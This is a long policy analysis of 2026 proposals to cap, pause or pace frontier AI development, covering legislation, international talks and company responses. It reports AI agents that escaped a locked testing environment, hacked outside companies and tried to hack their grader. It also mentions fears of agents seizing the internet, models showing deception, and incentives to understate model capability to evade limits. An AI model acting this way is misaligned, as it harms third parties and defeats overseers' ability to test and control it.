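Sanders's data center bill, like Bannon's quarantine, would stop exports of AI hardware to China. China could end Sanders's ban by adopting the laws the bill requires, whereas Bannon proposed no condition for ending his quarantine. A treaty on compute would require Americans and Chinese to inspect data centers in each other's countries, which is hard to reconcile with a quarantine.

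On 3 September, Sanders announced a new bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the text on 23 September. The bill would also create a federal Department of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

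The permanent ban covers only systems that nobody has built, while the pause would affect companies immediately. Like Hoel's axiom, the ban would need a measure that companies can calculate before building a system, such as training compute.

Most leading Democrats have not backed a pause on AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that in August likely presidential candidates avoided endorsing the pause sought by Senator Bernie Sanders. But Sanders was also early in late 2025, when he became the first member of Congress to back a data center moratorium. Most Democrats who were asked about the moratorium rejected it, yet less than a year later candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses. In September Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards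 and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

### Religious, labor and environmental groups

Some religious leaders supported a ban on superintelligence before the Pope published his encyclical. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Other religious conservatives want much less. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump about the dangers of AI but said they wanted it to advance responsibly rather than slow down.

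Social conservatives in Congress have mostly tried to protect children. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed in 2025 to ban AI companions for minors. The Washington event also included two parents whose children had killed themselves after harmful conversations with chatbots. Age limits could satisfy many of these campaigners without restricting the size of any model. But the two senators have also proposed that the Energy Department test the most advanced models before release, which could keep a dangerous one off the market.

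Workers have conflicting interests. Truck drivers and clerks may lose jobs to AI, but electricians and builders get work from data centers. Politicians in both parties have supported data centers partly because they create construction jobs for local union members. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, campaigned in California for a law requiring a human in every self-driving truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Such a law would protect drivers without stopping any construction. Sanders's data center bill is meant to appeal to both groups by requiring policies against job displacement and union jobs on future sites. But builders would have no new sites to work on until the moratorium ended.

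In December 2025, before Sanders introduced his bill, more than 230 environmental groups signed a letter asking Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers. Concern about AI's effect on the environment has grown over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). But in the later AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the government to minimize environmental harm, and Republicans cared more about growth and competition with China. An environmental group might accept a data center that ran on new wind and solar power, while someone who fears superintelligence would consider it as dangerous as any other.

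The coalition is therefore much better at stopping projects and bills than at designing a law. Its members can block the same building or oppose the same bill for different reasons, but to design a compute cap they would have to agree on the limit, who enforces it and a policy toward China.

### The executive order and the withdrawn models

No government had adopted a cap on training compute as of 5 December 2026. The European Union, California and South Korea attach legal duties to large training runs but do not forbid them. The United States limits the compute available to China through export controls, but sets no maximum for its own companies.

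The Trump administration has instead intervened after companies trained their models. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. The October analysis in Lawfare concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice.

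This power is strong, but it differs from a Butlerian limit because withdrawing a model keeps it from customers without stopping its developer from training a larger one. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A published compute cap would let a company know before training whether its model was legal, and would let outsiders see whether the government treated competitors alike.

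Trump has rejected limits on development itself. In September he called fears that AI threatened human existence "a hoax" and dismissed the idea of new federal safeguards, according to Shepard and Birnbaum. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was open to some regulation but said, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," arguing that the United States would lose the race.

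### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. People disagree about how much AI affected the result. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* says opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the elections. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

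Transformer's view fits the polls better. The small share of Wisconsin voters who put data centers first is probably a better guide to how people will vote than Politico's October survey, in which 47 percent of respondents said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed data centers. A question about a single issue makes people think about that issue, but they usually weigh several when they vote.

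Even so, the result has changed what Congress might do. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Subpoenas could help supporters of a cap by forcing companies to reveal how much compute they use and what for. In Transformer's view, strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Since likely Democratic presidential candidates avoided endorsing Sanders's proposed pause even before the election, rules on testing and disclosure seem more likely to pass than a cap. Those rules could still make a later cap easier to implement by giving the government information and trained staff.

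### Attempts to override state law

American states have gone further than Congress, and some Republicans have tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban would probably have blocked any state compute cap and California's later rules for large models, although states could still have applied their ordinary building and zoning laws to data centers.

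Even Republican voters opposed the ban, by 50 percent to 31, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. Seventy percent of the 1,022 voters surveyed, including 68 percent of Republicans, objected because it could weaken protections for children online. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for such protections, was leading a coalition against the ban, and its question gave respondents a reason to object. Still, the Senate vote shows that the proposal had little support even among politicians who like AI.

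Supporters of overriding state AI laws kept trying. In September 2025, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium on them. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also called for legislation to override these laws, except those on child safety and data center infrastructure. So although the administration wanted uniform rules for AI, it was willing to leave states a way to limit AI's growth through data center laws.

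Supporters of a compute cap have reason to oppose a federal override of state AI rules, because it would remove the states' thresholds and the chance to try stricter ones. But an effective cap would have to be federal anyway, since a company could train its model in another state. Some supporters might therefore accept a law that replaced state rules with a strong national limit. The 2025 proposal would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

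### China and the European Union

Trump and Xi have discussed AI without agreeing to limit its development. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

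The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), that agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. All of these commitments concern how people use AI. Neither government announced a cap on training runs, chips or data centers, or any way to inspect them.

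The incident channel could still be useful, because regular contact might build some of the confidence that Carlsmith thinks each side needs before it slows down. But a government can report incidents honestly while hiding a large training run, so a treaty would still need inspections.

China's existing rules restrict AI's output much more than its power. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should not collect training data from any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political material the government forbids. This limits training data, but developers can replace a rejected source with an approved one. Meanwhile, the government wants AI to be used more widely, and in August 2025 it set a target of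 more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents in key parts of the economy by 2030.

The European Union has the stricter law for powerful models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also bans practices such as social scoring and the mass scraping of faces to build recognition databases, but it does not ban models above a certain size.

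European governments are also paying for larger computers. The Commission plans to help finance several AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. With H100 chips, such a site could run at about the speed limit Aguirre proposes, and newer chips could take it past that limit. A European compute cap would therefore restrict projects that the European Union plans to subsidize.

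## How have AI companies responded?

Until 2026 most large AI companies resisted any limit on how powerful a model they could build. That year more than a thousand of their employees, and then several of their chief executives, asked for ways to slow AI down. The executives' proposals would not cap training compute, yet much of the industry opposes them.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, a Google engineer known for the programming library Keras, expressed the earlier view in 2023. He compared caps on the size or compute of AI models to "size caps on databases or transistor count caps on electronics" and called them pointless. He thought the technology itself needed no more regulation than databases or transistors do, but that regulation might be needed for reckless uses of potentially harmful software and for monopolistic behavior by companies that sell language models.

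Chollet also predicted that caps would age badly, and he was right about fixed caps, which become less effective as methods improve. His comparison with databases is weaker, because the owner of a larger database knows roughly what it will do, whereas nobody can reliably calculate which abilities a larger model will have. Since January 2025, American export rules have in fact used transistor counts to identify chips that may be too powerful to sell to China.

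Companies also fought rules much milder than a cap. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill set no maximum for either cost or computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

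The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. Someone who doubted this would ever be necessary could still sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

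Anthropic had already gone further on 4 June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week before the employees' statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

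### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In January, Amodei had said that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold, according to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). He also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he was less sympathetic to campaigns against data centers, which he considered "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties".

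On 12 September, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the OpenAI incident, a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

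He also argued that a delay had become more useful. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do show such behavior. He believes that an extra year or two spent making models reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger.

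Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps. Amodei said that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, backed him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They supported the general direction, and Hassabis said the details still needed work. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but Washington did little more. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by late October lawmakers and White House officials were losing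 patience with the executives and regarded them as a political liability.

### The November plan and a compute cap

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

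The most unusual part of the plan is the deployment lag, which Amodei calls a waiting period. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model for AI research, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The table compares the plan with a cap like Aguirre's.

| | Amodei's plan | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | AI research with a much stronger new model, and any training or release judged too dangerous | The size of training runs and the speed of AI systems |
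| What triggers it | A large gain in capability, or an official finding of risk | A number of FLOP |
| What it leaves free | Training runs of any size that officials do not block, new data centers, and research with older models | All training and use below the limits |
| When a company knows the answer | Only after assessment or testing | Before training starts |
| Effect of better methods | The rules still apply to stronger models | The same cap permits stronger models each year |

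Amodei's plan therefore avoids the main weakness of a fixed cap but depends much more on judgment. He wants a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power, but he prefers caps on the compute that companies use for research.

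The two also differ over how much time the waiting period would gain. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because the wait recurs with each improved model. The total delay is less than the sum of the waits because a company can continue its research with the previous model. These estimates are very uncertain, but both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 15 percent cap on research compute would cause a delay of about a year.

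Other parts of the plan are closer to existing law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting to keep ordinary fault-based liability. Aguirre, by contrast, wants strict liability for the most dangerous systems.

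Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he favors one limit on compute, American export controls on chips for China.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

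On the same day, OpenAI came closer than Amodei to proposing a limit on AI itself. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman argue for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

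They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity is a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average prediction error per token).

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the rule would require extra safeguards for any model below a set minimum.

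Such a limit applies to the result of training rather than the compute used, so better training methods would not erode it. Developers can predict the score of a large training run fairly well from smaller ones, so they would have some warning before they broke the rule. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Companies would also have a reason to make their models look worse at prediction than they are. Inspectors would need to test the model at several stages of training, on text the company had not seen.

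Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without these details, it is impossible to tell whether the proposal would ever stop a model.

Other companies were even vaguer. Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said there was "no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

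### The opponents

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that a large company with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, while a business that adapts many small models for its own use would have to pay them repeatedly.

His argument is sound for a law that covers every model, but the duties Amodei proposes apply to frontier models. A company that customizes a small model would have little to fear unless lawmakers set the threshold too low or lowered it later. Some safety advocates would want a low threshold, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards. The waiting period, at least, would mainly burden the leading companies, since a company that is catching up doesn't have a much stronger model to hold back.

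Others object to any coordination between the companies. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion column in The Patriot Post, includes the demand that companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

Many companies also want to protect open-weight models. Days before "Pacing the Frontier", nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the administration to defend open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign. Willison reports that it denied ever advocating a ban on such models but asked for action against large-scale distillation. A company could support both letters, since a slower frontier is compatible with open models below it. But open models would be hard to reconcile with a rule that lets the government block a dangerous model, because nobody can recall an open model after release.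 In his August manifesto, Mark Zuckerberg favored open models.

Chip makers have an interest in selling more chips, and Nvidia has opposed the controls that could enforce a cap. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could exploit them. This is a real risk for Aguirre's design, in which chips need regular permission to run, but the objection doesn't apply to inspections or a register of chips. Nvidia has since developed optional software that lets a data center's owner check where its chips are.

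### Campaign spending

Investors and executives also tried to influence the elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group founded in August 2025, reported raising $125 million that year. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman. The group wanted a national framework to replace differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta funded separate groups to support candidates in state elections. Anthropic instead gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

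Much of this money was spent opposing rules far weaker than a cap, since the RAISE Act requires safety plans and incident reports. Brockman's part in it is also in tension with the memo he signed in November, though he could consistently prefer one set of national rules to fifty sets of state rules.

The newsletter Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and that groups favoring safety did well. These results are probably stronger evidence that campaign money has limits than that the public supports a cap, since AI seldom decided votes.

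### Spending and self-restraint

The companies have kept buying computing power while asking for a slower pace. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, much of it for AI data centers. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Even so, the podcast interview *We are near the end of the exponential* covered whether Anthropic was buying too little compute, given how soon Amodei expected extremely powerful AI.

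The chips in new data centers can serve customers or support safety research, so building these centers doesn't prove that the executives are insincere. But outsiders can't tell how the companies use the chips. Larsen and Dean have proposed that companies publish an audited breakdown of this use. No leading company appears to have done so or to have capped its own compute.

A few companies have accepted other restrictions. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after the agent escape, "at a real competitive cost". Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until after 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

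Anthropic has announced more. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days.

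The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have considered the delays very costly.

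Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four. He puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues during the delay. Moving staff may also slow progress less than it once would have, since AI now does a growing share of the research.

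The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he raised the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that about six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days at most.

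Google has been less specific about restraint. The day before Hassabis endorsed the British proposal, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models, Constantin reports. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

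### Reasons for not slowing alone

The companies' main reason is competition. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company led by three months, a six-week halt to all its work would erase nearly half its lead. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind.

Amodei also argues that a leading company can improve the others. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that the strategy draws competitors into a race toward superintelligence as well as one toward safer practices, and he thinks even Anthropic's practices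 are far from adequate.

An agreement between companies may also be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Congress could solve the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, which would also remove most of the disadvantage a company faces against American rivals when it limits itself.

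Such a law would not apply to China. Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. A delay of three and a half to five months could use up most of the estimated American lead of four to eight months, so by his reasoning he could not ask for a much longer delay without an agreement with China.

In September, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that they only wanted regulatory capture. Anthropic's November measures partly answer his challenge. But no company has published how it divides its compute. Competition doesn't explain this, since publishing the figures would slow a company down very little. A company might fear that the figures would reveal its plans to rivals, but it could show the figures to an auditor first.
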